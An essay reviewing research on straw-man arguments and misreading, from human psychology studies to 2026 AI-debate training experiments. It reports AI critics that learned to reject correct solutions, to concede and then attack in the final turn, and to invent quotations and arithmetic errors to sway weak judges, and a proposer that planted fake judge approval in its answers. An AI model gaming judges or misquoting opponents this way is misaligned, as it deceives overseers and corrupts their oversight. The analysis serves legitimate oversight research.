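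The wording of a straw man matters too. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, ran three experiments in French. They measured whether readers found a reply coherent and proportionate, and whether they agreed with the speaker. Readers accepted a straw man more readily under these conditions:

- The speaker distorted one of the opponent's supporting arguments and left the overall position alone.
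- The speaker put the distorted claim next to the reply without the word *puisque* ("since"), which signals in French that a view belongs to somebody else.
- The speaker exaggerated something the opponent had stated outright, as opposed to something the opponent had only implied.

In one of the researchers' examples, a person says that having a child means a lot of financial charges. An opponent can exaggerate this to "financial ruin", which changes a single phrase, or recast it as a claim that the decision is only about money. Readers accepted the first kind of distortion more easily. The researchers think this is because wording close to the original feels familiar, so readers don't think about it as hard.

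In the train debate, the critic said that the proposer "claims every train runs and nobody is ever late". If the French results carry over, the first half of that distortion is harder to spot than the second, because it is close to the proposer's own words, "the trains run now", while the proposer said nothing like the second half. The critic also gave the judge a reason to check by writing "claims". It could have written "But not every train runs: the operator cancelled the 7.40 on 12 May", which attacks the same distorted claim without openly attributing it to anyone. A rule that requires accurate restatements would not cover this version, because it contains no restatement.

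Careful wording seems to have made straw men less damaging to the speaker without making them helpful. Across these experiments and a later set, readers agreed less with speakers who used a straw man than with speakers who gave a comparable fair reply, though they may not have known why. Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, found that readers easily notice that a speaker who uses a straw man disagrees with the target, whether they are asked about agreement or disagreement. But a judge can notice that the critic opposes the proposer and still be wrong about what the proposer claimed.

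### Readers punish the speaker but not the argument

Younis ran the three most informative experiments, each with 200 people, and preregistered them by publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Participants read six short exchanges about which of two charities should receive a donation. In one exchange, the choice was between a charity with low overheads and one that had high overheads but did more good per dollar. Speaker A always gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated A's position accurately, misstated it, or didn't restate it at all, before giving an argument for the other charity.

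B's own argument was identical in all three versions, and the accurate and inaccurate restatements had the same number of words. Every participant saw each version twice, with different charities. Younis had also asked 81 other people to rate the restatements' accuracy from 1 to 7, to check that readers could tell them apart. The inaccurate restatements averaged 2.54 and the accurate ones 4.88.

The first experiment measured how trustworthy B seemed, the second how reasonable B's reply was, and the third how persuasive B was and which charity participants would choose. The table shows how misstating A changed the average rating, in points on a seven-point scale. For the choice of charity, a positive number means a shift towards B's charity.

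| What participants rated | Compared with accurate restatement | Compared with no restatement |
|---|---|---|
| B's trustworthiness | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Reasonableness of B's reply | −0.74 | −0.67 |
| Persuasiveness of B | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Choice of charity | 0.00 | +0.11 |

The effects on trust and reasonableness are statistically significant, but none of the effects on persuasion are. Younis had predicted that misstatement would make B less persuasive. Younis thinks participants probably felt that B had treated A unfairly, but that the argument for the second charity was as good as before.

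This is a sensible way to read an argument, but it suggests that judges may not discourage misreading. The choice of charity is the closest thing to a verdict in these experiments, so a critic isn't penalized for losing the judge's respect if it keeps the judge's vote.

The result doesn't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Given the reported standard error, the shift in choice relative to no restatement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 points against B's charity to 0.38 points in its favour. Younis chose the sample size to detect differences of 0.2 points, but the choices varied too much for a difference that small to show up reliably. A small advantage could still matter in training, because a model plays very many debates and learns from slight differences in reward.

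These misstatements also fell short of a full straw man. Speaker B misstated A's position and then moved on to a separate argument, without trying to refute the misstated version. The experiments therefore left out the step from which a critic expects to gain. In the train debate, that step was using the cancelled 7.40 to refute "every train runs". A judge who separates conduct from argument, as Younis's participants did, would still have to notice that the refutation addressed the wrong claim.

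Restating A accurately did no better than not restating A at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, recommended restating opponents fairly and clearly before criticising them, partly because it makes them more willing to listen. Younis points out that this benefit is about the opponent's reaction, whereas participants in the experiments were onlookers. In a zero-sum debate, the opponent's willingness to listen doesn't help the critic, because only the judge votes. Earlier research on persuasion suggests that onlookers find speakers more credible and persuasive when they present the other side's argument and refute it than when they ignore it. So an accurate critic might do better than these results imply if it then answers the claim it has restated.

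### Can the reader see what the opponent said?

Younis's participants had little trouble comparing the two speakers, because A's words were part of the same short exchange. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, made the comparison harder in one task and easier in another. They showed 20 people 30 pairs of political arguments. In 20 pairs, the second speaker used a straw man, often by changing the scope of the first speaker's claim. For example, one speaker called for more help for refugees fleeing war, and the other replied that the country couldn't let in "anyone and everyone" without background checks.

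In the first task, participants saw each argument for a little over seven seconds, then answered a yes-or-no question about it from memory. When the question was about the first speaker's claim, the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high if it used that speaker's original wording as if it used the distorted version. The straw man may have interfered with participants' memory, or people may find it easier to confirm a true statement than to reject a false one. Seremeta and colleagues did not conclude that the straw man had changed what participants remembered.

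The participants then read the same pairs again, with both arguments on the screen and no time limit, and rated each argument's quality out of 10. They rated straw man replies 0.85 points lower than fair ones. However, the straw man and fair replies dealt with different topics, so the particular arguments may explain some of the difference. Political agreement had a much larger effect. All the participants were left-leaning, and they rated left-wing replies 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones, although they had been told to ignore their own views. On average, they gave left-wing straw man replies 6.01 and fair right-wing replies 3.12.

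Finally, an interviewer asked participants to explain their ratings. Participants mentioned the straw man in fewer than half of the exchanges that contained one, even though they were looking at each exchange for the third time. If catching a distortion means being able to point it out, their detection rate was below one half, the threshold below which distortion helped the critic in the invented example of the critic's votes. But they did give straw men lower ratings, so some of them may have sensed a problem they couldn't name, or noticed one and not mentioned it. The study had only 20 participants, all of one political persuasion, so its results don't establish a detection rate for judges in general.

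The studies differ partly because they measured different things. People can think a reply is unfair, as Younis's participants did, without changing their minds about the question. The studies also differ in how closely people read. Younis's participants read short exchanges and rated something after each one, which probably made them more attentive than somebody reading about a distant election. Younis did not vary how much the topic mattered to readers, so the third experiment is consistent with the overall result from 2009 but doesn't test whether inattentive readers are easier to fool.

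Another difference is who chose the distortion. Younis picked misstatements that readers could recognise, to test how people react to them. A debater trained on verdicts would learn to favour the distortions its judge missed. The experiments therefore probably overestimate how much such a debater would lose by misstating its opponent.

Readers need the original words to show that a critic has misstated them. With only the critic's version, they can at most notice that it sounds implausible. Judges in AI debate usually get a transcript that includes the proposer's turn, which puts them in the same position as Younis's participants if they look back. Misstatements are harder to catch when judges see only the last subclaims in a chain, since the distorted statement may be several steps earlier, or when debaters argue about a document that the judge can't read. AI critics have sometimes fabricated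 quotations, which a judge can't catch without the source.

### When the target accepts the distortion

All of this assumes that the target of a straw man recognizes it. Many theorists take this for granted. Louis de Saussure wrote that a straw man can't persuade its target, because nobody can be persuaded that they meant something they didn't. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, agrees that straw men are usually meant to persuade an audience but argues that they can also fool the target.

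This can happen to people who lack the concepts to explain their own reasons. Stevens imagines a woman in the early 1970s, Susan, who leaves her job because of what people would later call sexual harassment. Neither she nor her father knows the term. When he asks why she gave up an income that he depends on, she gives a confused account of what happened and how stressful it was. He replies that there are annoying people at every job. Susan can't say what is wrong with this description, so she accepts it, agrees that annoying colleagues are a poor reason for leaving, and asks for her job back the next day. Her father has refuted a reason she never had, probably in good faith, because he lacked the concept too.

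People are also vulnerable to straw men when they have forgotten how they reached a conclusion. Fabio Paglieri and John Woods argued in 2011 that it is often rational to keep a conclusion and discard the reasoning, since remembering every step takes effort. But someone who later has to defend the conclusion may be able to give only part of the argument, and an opponent can fill the gap with something weaker. Stevens considers this kind of straw man especially harmful because the distorted reasons can replace the real ones in the person's mind, making the real ones harder to recover.

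Stevens distinguishes Susan's situation from an ordinary dispute about meaning. If a job candidate claims to have written several books and the interviewer thinks edited collections don't count, the candidate can explain what they meant by "book". Susan can't explain what she meant, so asking her for a definition would not help. Cross-examination has the same problem, because a proposer that never had a definite meaning may adopt whichever one the question suggests.

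These are constructed cases, and Stevens does not estimate how common they are. But a language model could be vulnerable for a similar reason. If it receives the transcript at each turn but not the private reasoning behind its earlier statements, it has to work out what it meant from its own short text and the opponent's description of it.

Suppose the proposer in the train debate had answered the critic by saying that the 7.40 was an exception and every other train has run since March. That would be false, because the operator has cancelled 2% of trains. Defending the exaggerated claim would commit the proposer to it, and the critic could then quote it accurately. A judge who compared the critic's next turn with the proposer's last one would find no misreading, and would have to go back another turn to find where the distortion began.

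### How disagreements between people escalate

Misreading can also make the next misreading more likely, partly because of what people already assume about their opponents. In 1995, Robinson and colleagues asked people on opposing sides of disputes, including abortion, about their own views and what they thought the other side believed. The two sides overestimated how far apart they were. Someone who expects an extreme opponent will tend to choose the extreme reading of an ambiguous remark, and the opponent can then rightly complain of being misread.

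Such mistakes are easier to make in writing. Kruger and colleagues (2005) had people send one another sarcastic and serious statements. Those who used e-mail expected readers to tell the difference about 78% of the time, but readers did so only about 56% of the time, which is close to guessing. People who heard the statements spoken were right about 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that writers "hear" the intended tone in their own words and forget that the reader can't.

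Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026), in *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, tested how speaking rather than writing affects whole arguments. The experiments included 1,576 people and 1,842 conversations, on topics such as legalising drugs and paying reparations for slavery. The researchers paired people who disagreed and randomly assigned them to speak or write to each other. In the first experiment, with 292 people, those who spoke reported more understanding and less conflict than those who wrote. Adding video did not improve on speech alone.

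Understanding was consistently higher in speech than in writing, by about 0.38 standard deviations across three further experiments with 1,194 people in total. The effect on conflict was smaller, at 0.16 standard deviations, and was statistically significant in only one of the three experiments. One of them also compared a single exchange with several and found no clear difference in conflict. Contrary to these findings, participants in a final study expected speaking to be less constructive than writing, and 84% preferred to write if they expected to disagree.

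Part of the difference was that speakers used more *conversational receptiveness* than writers did, meaning wording that shows thoughtful attention to an opposing view. In 2020, Yeomans and colleagues identified features of such wording, including acknowledging the other person's point and hedging one's own claims. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In a separate experiment, readers found writers more persuasive when the writers had followed instructions for sounding receptive. Bevis and colleagues found that receptive wording predicted good outcomes more strongly in writing than in speech.

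A critic can use receptive wording and still misread the proposer. For example, a critic could write "I understand your point that every train now runs, and I can see why that matters", which is polite but misstates the proposer's claim. Hedged wording such as "the line may be somewhat more reliable" also gives the proposer more room to change the claim's meaning later. If judges reward receptiveness for its own sake, debaters will learn the phrases whether or not they have understood each other.

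Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared the first comment and first reply in Wikipedia editors' discussions that ended in a personal attack with those in similar discussions that stayed civil. Direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common before attacks, while greetings, thanks and hedges were more common in the civil discussions. Readers who saw only these opening comments identified which of two conversations would turn hostile 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

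Someone designing an AI debate should be careful about borrowing these early signs of human hostility. A direct question can sound like an accusation to an editor, but it is the best available way to find out what a debater meant. Training debaters to avoid every one of these signs would also train them not to cross-examine.

People tend to respond to hostility with hostility. *I understand you feel that way, but I feel this way* (2018) describes this as part of a general tendency to match the other person's style, and says one hostile remark can start a spiral. Hostility seems to affect onlookers less. In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (2023), people read messages from a science denier, sometimes followed by a rebuttal. Without a rebuttal, the denier's message lowered their attitudes by about half a standard deviation. They recognised hostile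 messages as less polite than neutral ones, but a hostile tone made very little difference to how persuasive a rebuttal was. Younis's participants also noticed bad conduct but decided on other grounds.

### What needs only an incentive to win

Some of these mechanisms depend on people being angry or wanting to protect their reputations, and there is no good reason to expect such mechanisms in AI debaters. A model may answer an insult with an insult because it learned from text in which people do. But training on verdicts would strengthen the habit only if insults won votes, and the evidence on hostile rebuttals suggests they win very few.

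The loss of trust that Younis measured also matters less. A person who misrepresents colleagues gets a reputation that hurts them in later arguments, but a judge who starts each debate with no record of the debaters can't hold earlier misrepresentations against them. Distrust could still affect a longer debate, as Younis suggests it might between people, if the judge gave less weight to the critic's later arguments. This would require the judge to count one bad restatement against unrelated claims.

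Exaggerating how extreme an opponent is can happen with or without emotion. People may do it because they sincerely misjudge the other side, but a critic that understands the proposer perfectly still has a reason to exaggerate, because an extreme claim is easier to refute. Advice that helps with sincere misjudgment, such as listening more carefully, would be useless against deliberate exaggeration.

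Rewarding a debater for whatever works is enough for it to exploit inattentive readers, near-copies of an opponent's words, and the burden that a straw man puts on its target. De Saussure noted that a distortion can put the target on the defensive, so that it has to explain what it said instead of supporting its position. In a debate with a limit of 100 words a turn, a critic might need only 10 words to exaggerate a claim, while the proposer needs 40 to quote the original, identify the change and restate the point. That leaves the proposer 60 words for its case and the critic 90. The critic benefits even if the judge accepts the correction in full, unless the judge also penalises the distortion.

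Competition can produce something like escalation without any hostility. Suppose one debater has the right answer and would win 70% of the judge's votes, with the rest going to its opponent, if both restated each other accurately. If only the opponent distorts, the first debater's share falls to 50%. If only the first debater distorts, its share rises to 80%, and if both distort, it gets 60%. These invented numbers describe a judge who is swayed a little by distortion but still tends to favour the truth.

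Each debater does better by distorting, whatever the other does, so both will learn to distort. The debater with the right answer then gets 0.6 of the votes instead of the 0.7 it would get from an accurate debate, and the debater with the wrong answer gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. Two people in a conflict spiral can often stop because both are worse off than when they started and would gain from a truce. The debaters can't make that bargain, because the one with the wrong answer would lose votes by returning to an accurate debate.

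## Do AI debaters learn to misread when they are trained to win?

Studies of people can only suggest what a model would learn from a judge's verdicts. In 2026, two teams trained debaters on such verdicts and then described what the debaters wrote. The proposers' answers improved, but critics in both experiments learned to attack correct solutions, and critics facing a very weak judge learned to misquote the proposer.

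Earlier training experiments revealed less about honesty because, as Kenton and colleagues note, debaters had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. They could win those debates only by misleading someone. In the 2026 experiments, proposers chose their own answers and critics could agree with them.

### Learning to condemn every solution

One team used Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B for both debaters and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer solved problems from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition questions. In the short format, the critic replied once and the judge then decided. In the longer format, the proposer answered the critique and the critic replied again. The critic had the last word in both formats.

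The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats did better than training the proposer against the judge alone, though not as well as training on the true answers. When Qwen3-30B also served as the judge, all the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

But the judge's verdicts got worse, even though the judge never changed. In the longer format, the Llama judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, for instance by calling it incomplete or not good enough as a proof. MATH problems require an answer, so demanding a complete proof arguably misreads the task. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger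 judge.

In the longer format, the critic also learned to say first that the solution looked correct and then declare it wrong in the final turn. This wastes the proposer's only reply, which comes before there is any objection to answer. It also leaves an obvious contradiction in the transcript. The jury in Asher's message exchange games would give the final turn a score of zero for going back on an earlier commitment, but the tactic often persuaded the Llama judge.

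Solutions improved even though the judge was rejecting so many good ones, because the training algorithm compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still score higher on average, so the proposer still learns to produce them. Learning would stop only if the critic became equally persuasive against correct and wrong solutions.

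These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the prompts for debate than into the prompts for the version without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues also object that the Qwen model had nearly mastered the problems before training began, and suspect that this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. A critic that sees few wrong solutions has few real errors to find, which may have created an unusually strong incentive for spurious critiques.

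### Harder problems and a better judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems and more capable models. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without an opponent, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the true answers. The last figure is the least certain because it comes from a single run, while the others pool three runs without an opponent and four with one. After the peak, accuracy without an opponent fell even as the proposer's reward kept rising, but accuracy with an opponent stayed near its peak. That stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer who has no answer key can't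 tell when to stop training.

The proposer that trained alone learned a form of misattribution, writing comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic who did not exist. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one published example, a boss puts nine letters on a pile, one at a time, and a secretary always types the top one. The proposer had to find how many typing orders were possible in the afternoon, given that letter 8 had been typed by lunchtime. It assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 already or might receive it after typing some of the others. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, which included the remark "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in these experiments).

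Proposers that faced a real critic did not develop this habit. Their critics learned two main strategies. One was to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often persuaded the judge. In one transcript, the proposer found a lower limit for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that it couldn't, and the judge correctly rejected the solution.

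The other strategy was to quibble over ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

Critics also misdescribed solutions. In one problem, the proposer had to find the values of x for which three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The proposer used the rule that the square of the middle term equals the product of the other two. It noted that the rule requires a nonzero first term, and said it would consider the case of a zero first term separately. It found that the terms in that case were 0, 1 and 2/3 and ruled the case out, but the critic called this a contradiction.

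The critic was partly right, because the proposer had used the rule to dismiss the very case it had set aside. But no ratio turns 0 into 1, so the case fails anyway and the answer, 64 or 1/4, is right. The critic still called its objection the "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase its instructions reserved for mistakes that prove the final answer wrong. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. A more resourceful critic might have noticed that x = 1/4 gives the terms −2, 0 and 0, and that some textbooks don't allow a ratio of zero. That objection would have been harder to dismiss by calculation, because it is about a definition.

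### Why the honest broker stopped conceding

The critic's default instructions did not prevent this. They described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, required it to say when the solution was correct, and counted misleading the judge as a failure. Critics often conceded early in training, but by late in training they rarely did, and they behaved the same way as critics told only to make the strongest case against the solution.

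A critic that only maximizes reward never has a reason to concede, because its reward is the share of the judge's eight votes that go against the proposer. When the solution is correct, the critic gets 0 if it concedes and all eight votes go to the proposer, but 1/8 if it quibbles and changes a single vote. Conceding also gets 0 when the solution is wrong, if the judge believes the concession.

Even a small reward can change behaviour if the training algorithm, like the one in the Qwen experiment, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a critic reviews a correct solution eight times. Seven times it concedes and earns 0. Once it quibbles and loses the debate by seven votes to one, but still earns 0.125. The average reward is about 0.016, so the quibble scores 0.109 above average and each concession 0.016 below. The algorithm therefore makes quibbling more likely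 and conceding less likely.

Averaging the votes makes this worse. Kenton and colleagues did so to get a smoother training signal, but it also rewards a critic for objections that lose. Suppose a quibble has a one in eight chance of changing each of eight independent votes. It earns 0.125 on average. If the critic earned a reward only by winning at least five votes, the same quibble would succeed about once in 800 debates.

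The critics could probably have been more honest if training had rewarded honesty. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for correctly judging whether solutions were right, and it learned reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. A model in this position may be able to recognize a correct solution and still learn to quibble more easily than to persuade honestly.

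The researchers told some proposers to give convincing but wrong answers, and at first they did. One wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. With training, the proposers abandoned the instruction and solved the problems properly, because correct solutions won more votes. But a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. Both results fit the explanation that debaters keep following an instruction only if doing so doesn't lose them votes.

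The judge's instructions included a warning that the critic had been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. The honest brokers had been told to do the opposite, but by the end of training the warning described their behavior fairly well.

### Invented quotations and the right to reply

The worst misreading appeared when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge. They stopped it from reasoning before it answered and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it could seldom solve the problems itself. Critics then mostly bluffed. They routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold type or capitals. The real errors they found were nearly always copying mistakes.

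The judge could have caught a made-up quotation by checking it against the solution, which was in the transcript. But that takes some reasoning, and this judge had almost no room to reason. The setup therefore made detection very unlikely, and the critics distorted whenever distortion was likely to go unnoticed, as one would expect from their incentives. The researchers do not report invented quotations when the critics faced the ordinary judge.

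Letting the proposer reply helped considerably when the judge was weakened. Verdicts stayed accurate longest in debates with a rebuttal, followed by debates without one and then training without an opponent. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order, and with a rebuttal it nearly matched the proposer's accuracy under the ordinary judge without one. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, a rebuttal made no difference because the verdicts were already staying accurate.

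Critics went on bluffing much as before, but the rebuttal seems to have worked by drawing the judge back to the mathematics. The proposers' rebuttals also became accusatory and full of capital letters, although the proposers were usually the ones being misrepresented.

An accusation of misreading can itself be misleading. In one of these debates, the proposer correctly solved a pair of equations and also analysed where a certain function rises and falls. The critic, Bob, described the analysis, called it crucial and asked the judge to examine it carefully, but named no error. One version of the critic's instructions recommended something close to this when the critic could find no error. The proposer still replied, "Bob misrepresents my argument."

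The accusation of misreading was mostly unfair. The critic described the analysis accurately, and its only real mistake was to call it crucial, since the proposer had reached the answer by solving the equations directly. The judge reached the right verdict, but it might have done so just as readily if the rebuttal had contained only the accusation. A debater can easily say "You have misread me" whether or not it is true, and a judge that doesn't compare the two passages can't tell whether it is.

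Models that haven't been trained to win debates seem less inclined to attack. In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) had five models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, answer the attacks from 97 exchanges in US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character. The models replied either as a generic debater or in the role of the candidate. The table shows how often each kind of reply occurred.

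| Who replied | Disputed the accusation | Disputed its relevance | Attacked the accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models in the candidate's role | 76% | 7% | 17% |

The averages conceal large differences between models. GPT 4.1 mini attacked the accuser in 3% of its generic replies, while Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in 24%. Gajewska and colleagues attribute the models' restraint to safety training, although they did not test models without it. They consider the restraint a weakness because attacking an opponent's credibility is normal in an election debate. In AI debate it would be an advantage if it lasted, but critics in the DeepMind runs also conceded often at first and no longer did so after training. Attacking someone's character is also different from misquoting them, so the benchmark can't show how often a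 model would misquote before debate training.

### Do longer debates help?

A right of reply can also help a proposer defend a wrong answer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, tested this in 2026 without training any models. For each problem, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model acted as judge. To imitate the effect of training, the researchers repeatedly drew a few candidates at random and kept whichever did best with the judge. They then checked how often the selected solutions were correct.

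Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming problems, because the judge gave high scores to wrong solutions that looked good. Adding a critique corrected this. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On formal proofs in the programming language Lean, however, a rebuttal helped proposers win more often but made their chosen solutions less accurate.

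The main results cover only 28 problems, which cost about $500 each. The prompts also forbade both sides from conceding, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have learned to stop conceding. Selection can only favour behaviour that an untrained model already produces occasionally. A habit like agreeing first and attacking in the last turn might never appear in 50 attempts, but training can build it gradually.

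### Does it matter what the critic writes?

In a post about their paper, Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because the developer keeps only the proposer's first turn after training. The critic's role is to make the proposer give a solution that can withstand the strongest possible attack. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, and say that the method can still be working as intended if the critic lies.

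The results partly support them. Proposers improved in both training experiments despite bad critiques, and even critics told to mislead the weakened judge barely lowered the proposers' peak accuracy. An example from Arcadia Alignment shows how a faulty objection can still lead to the right verdict. The problem was to find the average number of moves a walker moving at random needs to visit every point in a star-shaped network. The proposer's formula was wrong. For a star with two arms, each one step long, it gives 6, but the correct answer is 5: one move to reach the end of an arm, one to come back, and three more on average to reach the other end.

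In one critique, the critic calculated 6 and conceded that the formula matched, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. In another, the critic calculated 4 and claimed to have found a counterexample, and the judge lowered the chance to zero. Both calculations were wrong, but the second led to the right verdict. That is good enough for training the proposer, but it trains the critic to be confident in a false figure.

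The comparison with an attorney is less reassuring than it sounds. Attorneys may argue for clients they believe are guilty, but professional rules forbid them to invent evidence, and the other side will probably object if they misquote a witness. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their critics fell short of the ideal. The critics pointed out real mistakes but also made many silly attempts to sway the judge, such as insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

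The critic's conduct also affects the proposer if it is bad enough. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of critiques, the critic won so often that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. So the claim that critics may lie holds only while the judge can tell good solutions from bad ones fairly often. This is easier in mathematics, because a judge can ignore the critic and redo the calculation. Quibbles about real and complex numbers seldom won a majority with a judge that could solve most of the problems itself. The judge has no calculation to redo when the council asks whether its branch line is reliable, so a quibble about the word "reliable" might decide the debate.

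A more serious objection is that the proposer and the critic share one set of weights, so the model keeps what it learned from writing the critic's turns even if those turns are discarded after training. In the same post, Kenton and colleagues warn that a coding model rewarded for tampering with its tests might come to act more generally as though the ends justify the means. A model rewarded for inventing quotations seems open to the same danger. They did not test whether lying as a critic made their model less honest elsewhere, and they list the connection between debate training and deception as future work. Until someone measures this effect, the argument that only the proposer's first turn matters is incomplete.

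A critic that isn't trained can't learn to misquote its opponent, so this worry would be smaller if developers could train the proposer against a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment found that choosing the most persuasive critiques gave essentially no more accuracy than using ordinary ones from an instructed model. If that holds for real training, a fixed critic might be enough. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without an opponent, and concluded that the two roles have to learn together.

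The two findings may be compatible. A proposer can discover what a fixed critic always misses over a long training run, but has little chance to do so when training is replaced by picking the best of a few solutions. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might start to help only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one. A direct comparison over a full training run would show whether developers have to accept dishonest critics to get better proposers.

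### A game without critiques

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator only assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims, so it can't put forward a straw man, though the prover can still word its subclaims misleadingly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play a version of this game using questions about long reading passages. A stronger model checked the final subclaims.

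They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities by penalizing the squared difference between each probability and the truth. For example, an estimator that gives 0.9 to a false subclaim gets a penalty of 0.81. The prover earned rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. In theory, a dishonest prover should gain nothing against an accurate estimator.

Guan and Hou found that, in practice, the game consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information, as would happen if the estimator gave every subclaim a probability of one half. Guan and Hou conclude that even if a game rewards honesty at equilibrium, ordinary training may never reach that equilibrium.

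Guan and Hou also argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but their experiments give limited support for this. The debaters were copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and before training the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also scored the estimator only on its accuracy, whereas the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed sets the two players' rewards against each other. A larger model trained on the original rewards might behave differently. Still, Buhl and colleagues assumed in the safety case they sketched that training gets close to equilibrium, and in this experiment it did not.

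## How do judges misread debates?

Debaters can't spell out every step of an argument in 100 words, so a judge has to fill in what they leave out. In the train debate, a judge who fills gaps generously will read "the trains run now" as the proposer meant it but miss the equivocation over "reliable". A judge who fills in nothing will catch it, but will also treat the proposer's remark as a false claim about every train.

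### Generous and demanding judges

*Can we trust the judge?* proposes studying debate judges with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure separately how well people distinguish two things and how readily they say yes. Suppose judges score each argument on how convincing it looks. Bad arguments score 0 on average and good ones 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Judges accept any argument that scores above their cut-off, which is 0.25 for a generous judge, 0.75 for a middling one and 1.25 for a demanding one.

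Debaters can move these scores. A proposer with a bad argument can leave out the weak step and let the judge imagine a better one, while a critic facing a good argument can complain about everything it leaves out. The table shows the error rates for these invented figures before and after each trick moves the score by 0.5.

| Judge | Bad arguments accepted | The same, if the proposer hides the weak step | Good arguments rejected | The same, if the critic complains about gaps |
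|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 40% | 60% | 11% | 23% |
| Middling | 23% | 40% | 23% | 40% |
| Demanding | 11% | 23% | 40% | 60% |

Changing the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. Training against the generous judge mostly rewards vague proposers, while the demanding one mostly rewards critics who quibble. To reduce both errors, the judge has to get better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

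Accepting bad arguments does more damage in training than rejecting good ones, which is a reason to prefer a demanding judge. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a judge who stays at 50-50 until a debater provides a fully satisfactory reason, such as a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. The judge should stay there even if one debater was clearer and answered every point. This stops a debater from winning on style, but a debater who expects to lose can still gain by keeping the judge confused.

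Demanding judges also have trouble with long arguments. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for some of their physics answers and had about 30 steps before they were halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps all being true, 99% confidence in each gives 74% confidence in the conclusion. With 95% confidence in each, that falls to 21%, so a cautious judge would reject the argument without finding anything wrong with it.

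### Assuming that one debater is honest

To make the judge's task easier in the 2019 physics debates, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misled anyone. Under that assumption, any claim that both debaters accept is true, and a debater who tells a single lie must be the dishonest one. The judge can look for that lie instead of weighing two complicated cases against each other.

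Barnes and colleagues knew that both debaters might lie in practice, but they argued that the judge's assumption that one debater is honest only needs to work when it is true. If an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, however the judge treats two liars. They had not settled how the assumption would affect training, where neither debater starts out playing well.

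The assumption can lead a judge to rule against an honest debater who words something badly. Suppose that loose wording makes honest debaters appear to contradict themselves in 10% of debates, and that dishonest debaters appear to do so in 30%. If these slips are independent, only the honest debater slips in 7% of debates (0.1 × 0.7) and only the dishonest one in 27% (0.3 × 0.9). When only one debater slips, a judge who rules against that debater will be wrong about 21% of the time (7/34). A judge who follows the instruction literally will still feel certain every time, because a perfectly honest debater would never contradict itself.

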